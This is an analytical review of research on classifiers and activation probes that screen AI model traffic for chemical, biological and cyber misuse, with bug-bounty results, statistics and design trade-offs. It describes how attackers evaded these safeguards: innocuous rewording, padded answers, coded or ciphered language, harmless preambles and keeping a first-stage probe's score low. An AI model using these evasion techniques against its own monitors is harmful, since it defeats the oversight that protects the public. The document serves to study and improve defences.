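Sharma and colleagues used rubrics to judge the first large human test of their classifiers. They ran it through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning that each sent at least 15 requests and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

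Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a report describing a successful strategy. For most of the programme, participants could also find out which of their answers had passed and resubmit once. The researchers estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calculated this from usage logs adjusted with participants' own estimates, which may have made the total too high.

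| Result of the human test | |
|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 113 |
| Reports with at least half the detail on all ten questions | 0 |
| Reports with at least half the detail on more than six questions | 9 |
| Most questions answered in one report, at the detail of an unguarded answer | 5 |
| Most questions answered by one person across all reports, at that level of detail | 6 |

No participant found a universal jailbreak by this standard, but the questions varied greatly in difficulty. At half the detail, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different set of ten questions could have noticeably changed the result.

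The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that strict blocks many attacks because it blocks so much of everything, so its result doesn't carry over to a product that people would use. An improved version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and did better on a sample of the participants' prompts. But the participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody in the programme had tried to beat the improved version.

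In the most successful reports, participants mainly either reworded forbidden questions to look innocuous or obtained very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. They judge many of the high-scoring answers to be much less useful than answers from an unguarded model.

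The rubrics were probably too generous. In this test, an answer could pass on points alone. When the researchers later required answers to address the original question as well, fewer harmless answers were graded as harmful.

An answer can cover much of a rubric just by being long. Suppose each paragraph of general technical writing has a 5% chance of touching on any given topic in a 12-topic rubric. A four-paragraph answer then covers about two topics on average. A 20-paragraph answer covers nearly eight, as many as a typical unguarded answer, even though it wasn't written to help with the forbidden question.

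Each point still records a specific technical detail that the expected answers also contained and the classifiers let through. Rewording a question doesn't make that information any less useful to the person asking. Harm assembled across a response would also look like a long answer with half of the expected details scattered through harmless material, and no single passage alarming enough to trigger a stop.

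That person's expertise makes a large difference. An expert can pick the relevant details out of a long general answer and apply them to the real target. A non-expert may not know which details matter, or whether they still hold for a different substance. The researchers are mainly worried about non-experts, so padding and rewording do reduce the danger they have in mind, though the test didn't measure by how much.

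Participants got paid once an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to continue past that point until the answer was useful. The researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

The rubrics were probably too weak to show how much dangerous information got out, but that doesn't mean little did. The claim that the high-scoring answers were not very useful comes from the team that built the classifiers. In a better test, independent chemists would rate how far a non-expert could get with each answer, without knowing which system produced it. They could also remove the padding and judge whether the remaining details form a usable whole.

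Such ratings would also assign a value to partial detail. In their toy model of a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues assume that an answer with half the detail gives a 50% chance of completing a step. Knowing half of a four-digit door code, however, gives only a 1% chance of opening the door on the first try. Neither figure comes from measurements of a real procedure.

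## Scoring the answer with and without the question

Output-only classifiers read the answer but not the request. When a reply starts "Sure, here is the recipe", they cannot distinguish a cake recipe from a poison recipe from those words alone.

An output-only classifier gives an answer y the same score whatever the request x was. Its best possible score is therefore an average over all the requests that could have led to that answer:

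P(harm | y) = Σₓ P(x | y) · P(harm | x, y)

Suppose a chatbot replies "Yes, that amount is enough" 1,000 times, 990 times to people who are baking and 10 times to people who have said they want to poison someone. The best score a classifier can give from the reply alone is 0.01 every time, so any threshold stops all 1,000 replies or none. A classifier that also reads the request can score the 10 harmful replies near 1 and the rest near 0.

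Long answers usually reveal their subject, so the request matters less. But an attacker can try to get an answer that makes sense only when read with the request. Anthropic found that its output-only classifiers were vulnerable to attacks that disguised harmful content or scattered it through a longer text.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the request. The system stores and reuses its computations for the request, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. The researchers didn't train a new classifier, because their existing request classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too.

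The two systems were compared by paying people to attack them. Participants looked for a strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the questions. It succeeds on a question if the answer's rubric score is at least half that of a model without safeguards.

| | Separate request and output-only classifiers | Exchange classifier |
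|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Queries from attackers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack, as reported by participants | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Compute | baseline | 50% more |

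The exchange classifier had less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query. It also refused only about half as much production traffic, so the improvement didn't come from being stricter with ordinary users.

The counts are small, though. If both systems were equally hard to beat and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions were almost as frequent against the exchange classifier (one in 226,000 queries) as against the older pair (one in about 174,000).

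A later system, which ran two exchange classifiers in sequence, adds some support. It had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as the single exchange classifier. Combining the results for both exchange systems lowers the probability of so large a difference by chance to about 8%. But Cunningham and colleagues had changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions by then. Both calculations also treat the vulnerabilities as independent, although one skilled participant may have found several.

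The original comparison changed the guarded model as well as access to the request. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues expect the change of model to matter little, because earlier results suggested that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers.

A bigger concern is that some of the improvement may come from using a larger model. The older output classifier was a small model, whereas the exchange classifier scored answers with a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why it used 50% more compute. A cleaner test would run one model on the same attacks with and without the request.

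### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising an answer makes the guarded model worse at producing it. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy was 74.2% without a disguise, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another.

Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If the model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, it could answer about 66% of the questions without a disguise, 32% under the milder disguise and 10% under the harsher one. Losses of this size would seriously hinder an attacker who needs many correct answers in a row.

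The researchers find this only partly reassuring. The two disguises differ so much in how much they degrade the model's performance that attackers could probably find others that do less damage. The test also didn't include a disguise that makes the answer unintelligible without the request, so it doesn't measure how much such disguises degrade performance. An exchange classifier should have its greatest advantage against them.

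### When the request determines the score

Giving a classifier the request creates a risk that the score will depend on the request and hardly at all on the answer. Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of evidence should combine:

log-odds(harm | x, y) = log-odds(harm | x) + log [ P(y | x, harm) / P(y | x, no harm) ]

The first term reflects the request alone, and the second reflects what the answer adds. Suppose that 60% of answers to a certain request are harmful, so the odds of harm are 1.5. If the guarded model then writes a refusal in words that are 100 times as common in harmless answers as in harmful ones, the odds fall to 0.015 and the probability of harm falls to about 1.5%. A classifier that ignores the second term keeps its score at 0.6 whether the model refuses or complies.

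Lenin and colleagues found this problem in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 and call the resulting errors prompt-driven false positives. The classifier fires at or near the first token of refusals, educational answers and harmful answers alike.

The first training set encouraged this, because almost all of its unsafe responses are harmful from the first token. In 99.3% of all responses, safe and unsafe, the first and last tokens have the same label. The first token may be just "The" or "Sure", so nearly all the evidence at that point comes from the request. A classifier that keeps its initial score is then seldom penalised for missing a later change.

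### The matched-pair test

In a matched pair, both answers respond to the same request, so the first term is the same for both and any difference between their scores must come from the answers.

Lenin and colleagues built 332 such pairs. In each pair, the unsafe answer starts harmlessly and becomes harmful partway through, while the safe answer stays harmless. A classifier gets a pair right if it flags only the unsafe answer. The table compares the first model's results with those expected if it flagged each kind of answer as often as it actually did, but its verdicts on the two answers in a pair were independent.

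| The classifier fired on | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Number expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unsafe answer only (correct) | 13.9% | 46 | 107 |
| both answers | 45.8% | 152 | 91 |
| neither answer | 40.4% | 134 | 73 |
| the safe answer only | 0% | 0 | 61 |

Lenin and colleagues point to the last row. They argue that a classifier that used the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, so one that never does must be relying on the request, which the twins share.

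The zero doesn't establish this on its own, because a perfect classifier would also never get a pair backwards. It is informative alongside the two rows above it, which show that the classifier gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs. The answers did have some influence, because a classifier that used only the request would not have separated the 46 pairs that this one got right.

The timing of the flags also suggests that the request influenced them. On the unsafe answers, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset, when the answer contained nothing harmful. But the twins share much of their vocabulary as well as their request, so an alarming word in a harmless opening could explain some of these flags.

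Scores at the very start of the answer are harder to explain that way. Lenin and colleagues ran an intermediate version of the classifier on the six public test sets, and 37.4% of its false positives came within the first three tokens. The score at the first token was 0.59 for the harmless responses it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not. One token contains very little information about an answer, so almost all of that gap must come from the request.

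The 134 pairs with no flag at all are as worrying as the false alarms. In these cases the request apparently did not look alarming enough, and the classifier then missed harm that began partway through the answer. Developers check output largely to catch this kind of harm. An output classifier that relies on the request mostly repeats the request check, so the two checks miss many of the same cases.

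### Withholding one side

Researchers can also test for dependence on the request by removing the answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected responses from seven open-weight language models to 6,000 requests. The source datasets labelled 53% of the requests malicious, but only 8.5% of all requests (509) led any model to give a harmful answer, and only 18 led all seven to do so.

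At least 93% of the responses to requests labelled malicious were safe, so a classifier that followed these labels would mostly block safe answers. This is partly because two of the four source datasets used "malicious" to mean attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for harmful content.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five guards on requests with their complete answers, and tested them with and without the answers. Four of the guards had F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.54 from the request alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with the answer. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, had the lowest score from the request alone (0.13) and the highest with the answer (0.81).

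This test measures something different from matched pairs. A guard that does fairly well without the answer has learned to use the request, but it may still weigh the answer properly when it has one. The four guards' scores improved when they received the answer. Without it, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe.

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) instead tested how Llama Guard 3's verdicts on complete answers changed when they removed the request. The requests and answers were in English and Southeast Asian languages.

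| Exchanges with a harmful request | With the request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer: guard wrongly flags it | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful answer: guard recognises the request as harmful but passes the answer | 16% | 26% |

Tasawong and colleagues interpret the change as evidence of a shortcut, because a harmful request made the guard more likely to flag even a safe answer. But by the formula above, a harmful request should raise the score somewhat. With the request included, this guard wrongly flagged 3 more of every 100 safe answers and missed 10 fewer of every 100 harmful ones.

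Whether the classifier should read the request depends on how often the guarded model complies with harmful requests. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 7 of 100 such requests, the highest rate consistent with Mishra and colleagues' figures. Reading the request then prevents about 0.7 misses and causes about 2.8 false alarms, or four false alarms for every additional harmful answer caught. A developer might well accept that ratio for weapons but reject it for milder subjects.

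The same guard misclassified over 99% of the exchanges in which a harmless request got a harmful answer, often treating both as safe. Removing the harmless request made little difference to the verdicts, so the guard seems to have failed to detect the harm in the answers themselves, rather than using the request as a shortcut.

### Repairing the shortcut

Lenin and colleagues found that adding more harmless answers on sensitive subjects didn't remove the prompt-driven false positives, but the second training set worked. Its 106,043 responses include an unsafe counterpart for every safe answer. Many of these counterparts start harmlessly, so the classifier has to change its score partway through the response.

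In an early attempt, Lenin and colleagues used different language models to write the safe and unsafe twins. After training on these, the classifier got 88% of the matched pairs right, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on the public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this discrepancy to writing style. If one model writes all the safe answers and another all the unsafe ones, a classifier can replace the old shortcut with a new one, separating the pairs by recognising the writer. The researchers therefore made sure that both twins in a pair came from the same model.

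Training on the new pairs produced a corrective model that depended less on the request but was not better overall. In one early round, its F1 on the public test sets was 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the base model. Its scores fell within a narrower range, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before. This is why the released model averages the weights θ of the base and corrective models:

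θ_released = ½ θ_base + ½ θ_corrective

In a classifier with a single linear layer, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the logits. HaloGuard 2.0 has many layers, so this is only a rough guide to its behaviour, but it suggests why the method both helps and hurts. The logits in the table are invented.

| | Base logit | Corrective logit | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
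| Safe answer to an alarming request | +3 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Harm midway through the answer to an ordinary request | −3 | +4 | +0.5 | 0.62 |

Neither score is high enough to trigger HaloGuard 2.0's stop rule, so the averaged model lets both answers through. It avoids the base model's false alarm but misses the harmful answer that the corrective model caught.

The average had a higher F1 than the corrective model alone but lower onset recall, the share of harm a classifier detects when the harm starts partway through an answer. In an earlier round of development, onset recall was 47.6% for the average and 72.6% for the corrective model. Moving from the average to the corrective model gained about five points of onset recall for each point of F1 lost. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a developer who cares most about catching harm early may prefer a mixture that gives the corrective model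 more weight.

Even these recall figures may be optimistic, because the same process produced the matched pairs and the corrective training set. This favours models trained on that set, even though the requests in the pairs don't appear in the training data. Lenin and colleagues don't give a matched-pair score for the released model, so it is unclear how much of the shortcut survived the averaging.

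### What early detection proves

Reports of very early detection look different in this light. On a test set where every harmful answer follows a harmful request and every harmless answer follows a harmless one, a classifier that ignored the answers could get a perfect result:

| What the score responds to | Ordinary test set of this kind | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The request | flags every harmful answer at its first token, with no false alarms | fires on both answers or neither |
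| Alarming words | flags most harmful answers at the first alarming word | often fires on both answers |
| Usable harmful content | flags harmful answers at the onset | fires on the unsafe answer only |

A classifier that doesn't use the answer at all scores best on the usual measure, which is how early it fires. Testing the classifiers on safe answers to the same requests would show how many of the early flags that Li and colleagues report were triggered by the request rather than the answer.

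An early flag can also come from the answer itself. Mishra and colleagues gave their guards only the first part of each answer and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. With 30% of the answer, the guards reached about 85–95% of their score for the full text. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.05 with the request alone, 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with the full answer, so its early success must come from the answer.

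A likely reason is that the opening of an answer often shows whether the guarded model is refusing or complying. This is useful, but it doesn't help with an answer that starts out harmless and turns dangerous later. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by having the answer start with a harmless preamble. They also didn't run their guards as a live monitor, so they don't know how many safe answers such a monitor would cut off.

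Classifiers may also flag text early because they react to alarming words. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, then compared the first marked token with where streaming classifiers flagged the response. The Streaming Content Monitor and the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard both tended to flag the response before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned to react to individual keywords.

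Their test doesn't distinguish this from a reaction to the request. Attaching the same answer to a harmless request could separate the two, because an early flag caused by the original request would then disappear. Some of the flags may also have been only slightly early, because the annotators marked tokens with explicitly risky content, and a sentence can become recognisably dangerous a few words before that. This may partly explain why the Qwen team, which had people mark whole sentences, found most first flags inside the first unsafe sentence.

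A low false positive rate is partial evidence that a classifier isn't just judging the request. *SentGuard* reports that its sentence-level classifier flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses, and offers this as evidence that its early detections don't come from excessive caution. The figure rules out a classifier that flags everything. It is evidence that the classifier uses the answer only to the extent that the safe responses answer requests as alarming as those behind the unsafe ones. If the safe responses all answered questions about cooking and homework, a classifier that ignored every answer would still have a low false positive rate.

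The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which began as a classifier of requests. Cunningham and colleagues report no matched-pair test, and their attack results can't replace one, because a participant who submits a forbidden question fails whether the classifier reacts to the question or to the answer. The difference would matter to a toxicologist whose question sounds like an attacker's but would have led to a harmless clinical summary.

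## Scoring from the model's own activations

Anthropic's exchange classifier used a lot of compute because a fairly large language model had to process every request and answer, which the guarded model had already processed while writing the answer. At each token, every layer of the guarded model computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe calculates a harm score directly from these activations, so no second model has to process the text.

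### A weighted sum

Cunningham and colleagues define the probe's score after t tokens as

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training changes only w and b, not the guarded model.

Suppose a model has only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe has the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0 and the constant −1. The logit is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. If the first activation dropped to 0, the logit would be −2.5 and the score 0.08. As with other streaming classifiers, the score is for the whole prefix.

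Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the guarded model itself needs 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001%. The layer count can be inexact, since the separate classifier would still need about 2,000 times as many operations as a probe ten times as large.

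Only someone who can read the model's activations can get this saving. A company that rents a model through an API normally can't read them, but it can run a text classifier such as HaloGuard 2.0 beside any model. A probe's weights also fit only one model's activations, so a developer will probably need to train a new probe for each new model.

### What the activations could add

Some attackers get the guarded model to replace chemical names with innocuous words. To continue such an answer correctly, the model has to track what each word stands for, so its activations may contain this information even though the answer doesn't. An output-only classifier would have to guess the meaning, and an exchange classifier would have to work it out from the request.

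Anthropic compares the activations to Claude's "gut intuitions" about a request, but a probe has no information that a separate classifier with the same text lacks, because the guarded model computes its activations from that text. The probe's advantage is that a larger model has already done much of the interpretation. A small classifier may fail to decode a cipher that the guarded model handles easily, though a larger classifier might also decode it.

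Some evidence suggests that the advantage is real. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on ordinary models and then applied them to versions fine-tuned to communicate in character-level ciphers. The probes still worked, with an AUROC of up to 0.9885. But the paper also reports that streaming probes tend to react to sensitive technical terms in harmless requests, so a probe can evidently learn the same shortcut from activations that a classifier learns from words.

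*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) helps to explain why. Using only 100 labelled examples of each kind, it found a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in 12 models. This worked even in models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. But the direction depended on how the activations were collected. The last token of the request gave a direction almost perpendicular to the one given by the highest values over all tokens, and removing one left the other almost intact. So a probe finds a pattern that separates a particular set of examples, rather than a single representation of harm, and that pattern may consist partly of features that merely accompany harm in those examples.

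The same paper warns against relying on AUROC. One 9-billion-parameter classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. Products need false positive rates far below 1%, and a high AUROC guarantees very little about how many harmful requests a classifier will catch at those rates.

A linear probe may misclassify text whose harm is spread across several sentences. In the example of the two doors with two-digit codes, if the activations contained only a separate signal for each digit, the probe's logit would be a sum of one term per digit. Such a sum can't flag both working codes without also flagging a harmless pair. The probe can separate them only if the guarded model has computed something about the combination, such as an activation that is high when a code is complete. The model seems likely to have done this if the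 user asked for the code, and less likely if the facts came up in passing.

A probe can use the guarded model's entire context. HaloGuard 2.0 can miss the connection between two distant facts when they fall into different windows, but the activations a probe reads at the later fact can still reflect the earlier one.

### Anthropic's first probes

Anthropic's researchers began by scoring requests alone. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about making biological weapons. They compared the probes with separate classifiers of four sizes. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked earlier Claude models.

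| Method | Compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activations of the whole prompt | 0.1% | below the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe with a moving average of its token scores | 0.1% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the last token of an added question about harm | 3% | about the same as the moving average |
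| Copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained to detect harm | 4.25% | close to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. Averaging over the whole prompt worked badly on long prompts, where a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average.

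The researchers also tried using a cheap method to decide which prompts an expensive classifier should check. If the cheap method costs C₁, the expensive one costs C₂, and a fraction f of harmless prompts goes on to the expensive one, the cost per prompt is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

With a probe at 0.1%, a classifier as large as the guarded model (100%) and f = 0.05, the total is 5.1%, about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. In the experiments, the best combinations cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

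Nobody had attacked these probes directly, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that they might be less robust than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. A prompt that changes how the guarded model processes a request also changes the probe's only input, whereas an attacker facing a separate classifier has to get past two different networks at once.

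Anthropic now makes the opposite claim, that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the model's output. The argument has some force, because an attacker who wants a correct answer needs the guarded model to represent the dangerous content somewhere. But the probe detects that content only if its weights pick up the way the model represents it, so an attacker could evade the probe by changing the representation while leaving the content in the activations. Tests in which people attack the probe itself are needed to determine which consideration matters more.

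### Tests on 7,000 attacks

The later probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* scores the whole exchange while the guarded model is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using probabilities from a larger classifier built from the same model as labels. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training on more than about a quarter of the available data didn't improve the probe.

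On the paper's test set of about 7,000 attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than another about a third of that size. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

With activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and attacks consistently succeeded more often with fewer layers. A single layer can still carry substantial information. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three public test sets. That project did not test the probes against attackers, so these scores can't be compared with the 1.4%.

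Smoothing worked best with an averaging window of about 16 tokens. Shorter and much longer windows did worse. The softmax-weighted loss, combined with smoothing, also beat the running-maximum loss that Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues mention this in only one sentence and give no numbers. Setting the classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat evidently didn't make them flag harmless scientific requests at the same rate.

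The 7,000 attacks were a fixed set, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The researchers cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the probe was not tested on longer ones.

### Different mistakes

The probe was most useful when combined with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the two logits, and the attack success rate fell well below that of the probe or the classifier alone. Combining the two separate classifiers with each other helped much less.

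They attribute this to the classifiers' errors being less correlated. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2% of attacks. If they miss the same attacks, using both is no better than using one. If their misses are independent, only 0.04% of attacks get past both. Averaging the logits captures only part of this gain, because one classifier's confident miss can outweigh the other's correct alarm.

The researchers compared how the classifiers ranked the same attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking and the Haiku classifier's were less alike than those of the two separate classifiers. A low correlation alone doesn't show that the probe adds useful information, since random noise in its scores would also lower the correlation. Averaging the scores improved the result, which is stronger evidence because averaging in pure noise would have made it worse.

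The team chose the weights that worked best on the test set, which inflates the result slightly. But equal weights did nearly as well, so this choice can't account for much of the improvement.

### The two-stage system

The production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the probe twice. It scores every exchange as the answer is being written, and if its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final logit is

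z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The examples in the table are invented. In them, the system escalates an exchange when the probe's logit is above −2 and blocks it when the final logit is above 0.

| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery question | −7 | not run | −7 | passes |
| Advanced lecture on toxicology | +3 | −5 | −0.60 | passes |
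| Procedure in coded language | +4 | −1 | +1.75 | blocked |
| Procedure in plain language | +3 | +4 | +3.45 | blocked |
| Procedure that the probe misses | −4 | not run | −4 | passes |

In the lecture, the probe reacts to the technical content and the separate classifier corrects it. In the coded answer, the probe's high score makes up for the classifier's miss. The last row shows the design's weak point, since the separate classifier never receives the exchange, even if it would easily have caught the procedure. An attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low can therefore evade the whole system.

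A low threshold for escalation makes this harder. In the month of live traffic, about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges (5.5%) went to the separate classifier, and about 50 (0.05%) ended in a flag. The probe can escalate a lot of ordinary science because the combined score clears more than 99% of escalated exchanges. Escalation can add a delay, but only for those 5.5%.

In 2025, OpenAI used a topic filter as its first check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determined whether an exchange was about biology, and a second classifier that used more compute then examined the exchanges that were. A topic filter escalates harmless biology exchanges by design, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to detect attempts to get dangerous information.

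### Results under attack

Anthropic ran programmes that paid people to attack this system and an earlier two-stage system, which used a small separate classifier instead of a probe for its first check.

| | Earlier two-stage system | Production system with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Compute, relative to the older pair of classifiers | 27.8% | 3.5% |
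| Production traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Attempts by participants | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions) | 5 | 1 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions | 0 | 0 |

The clearest gain is in compute, since the new system uses 3.5% as much as the older pair of classifiers. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues' system did, the new one adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%. However, its refusal rate is about 40% higher than that of the earlier two-stage system.

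The evidence that the production system is more robust is weak. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But if the two systems were equally robust and their six vulnerabilities were spread randomly across all attempts, the production system would have at most one of them about half the time. Even compared with the older pair of classifiers, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a result this good would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

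According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme itself had found no attack on that system that worked on all eight questions. Its failure to find one was therefore poor evidence that none existed, and the same may be true of the production system, which received about a third as many attempts.

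The attackers in these programmes were outsiders, but Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the rubrics and graded the answers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but don't report what each of them found. The compute and refusal figures are Anthropic's own measurements.

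### Very long inputs at Google

A probe that works on short texts can fail badly on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Some requests included entire code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Part of the problem is that averaging dilutes the scores of a short request in a long prompt. Suppose 200 tokens of a harmful request each have a logit of +8 and every other token in the prompt has a logit of −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is +0.8, so a threshold of 0 catches the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is almost exactly −1, and the same threshold misses it. Taking the highest score instead avoids the dilution, but then a single high-scoring token anywhere in the 900,000 can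 cause a false alarm.

The table gives results for several designs. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average. The last column covers attacks that a language model rewrote as stories.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
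| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest average of any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The moving average from Anthropic's 2025 study caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts. The ten-token window did almost as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.

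None of these designs reliably detected disguised attacks. The ten-token probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, missed more than four in ten of the rewritten attacks. They state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

They also combined the probe with a language model, in a slightly different way from Anthropic. Requests with very low probe scores go through, those with very high scores are blocked, and only the uncertain ones go to the language model. The probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap.

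Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on requests and didn't examine whether one could flag an answer partway through. Their results are a reason for caution about long contexts, but they don't measure how well a probe would stop a dangerous chemistry answer.

### Probes in use in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the same two-stage arrangement for cyber misuse. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and Anthropic passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, which decides together with the probe. In one of the company's own tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build software exploits, after an average of 27 turns.

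Fable 5 has the blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic uses on all its recent frontier models, and also broader ones that divert requests to a weaker model. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

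The Fable 5 card lists robustness tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants, other outside testers and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic concludes from these tests that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. The tests concern the cyber safeguards, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the chemical weapons classifiers would withstand a determined attacker.

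## What a classifier of single responses is never shown

If two users send the same request and receive the same answer, a separate classifier or a linear probe must give both exchanges the same score, even if one user is revising for an exam and the other needs only this answer to complete a weapons procedure.

The argument has three premises:

1. The score depends only on the request x and the answer y, so it is some function f(x, y).
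2. A legitimate user and a hostile one can have the same x and y.
3. The application ought to let the answer through for one of them and stop it for the other.

If all three hold, every threshold on f(x, y) gives the wrong result for one of the two users.

The third premise fails for the most dangerous answers. A complete production procedure for a nerve agent is too dangerous to give to anyone, so the application should stop it for both users. The premise holds for much dual-use text, which is useful to many people but which a few could use to cause harm.

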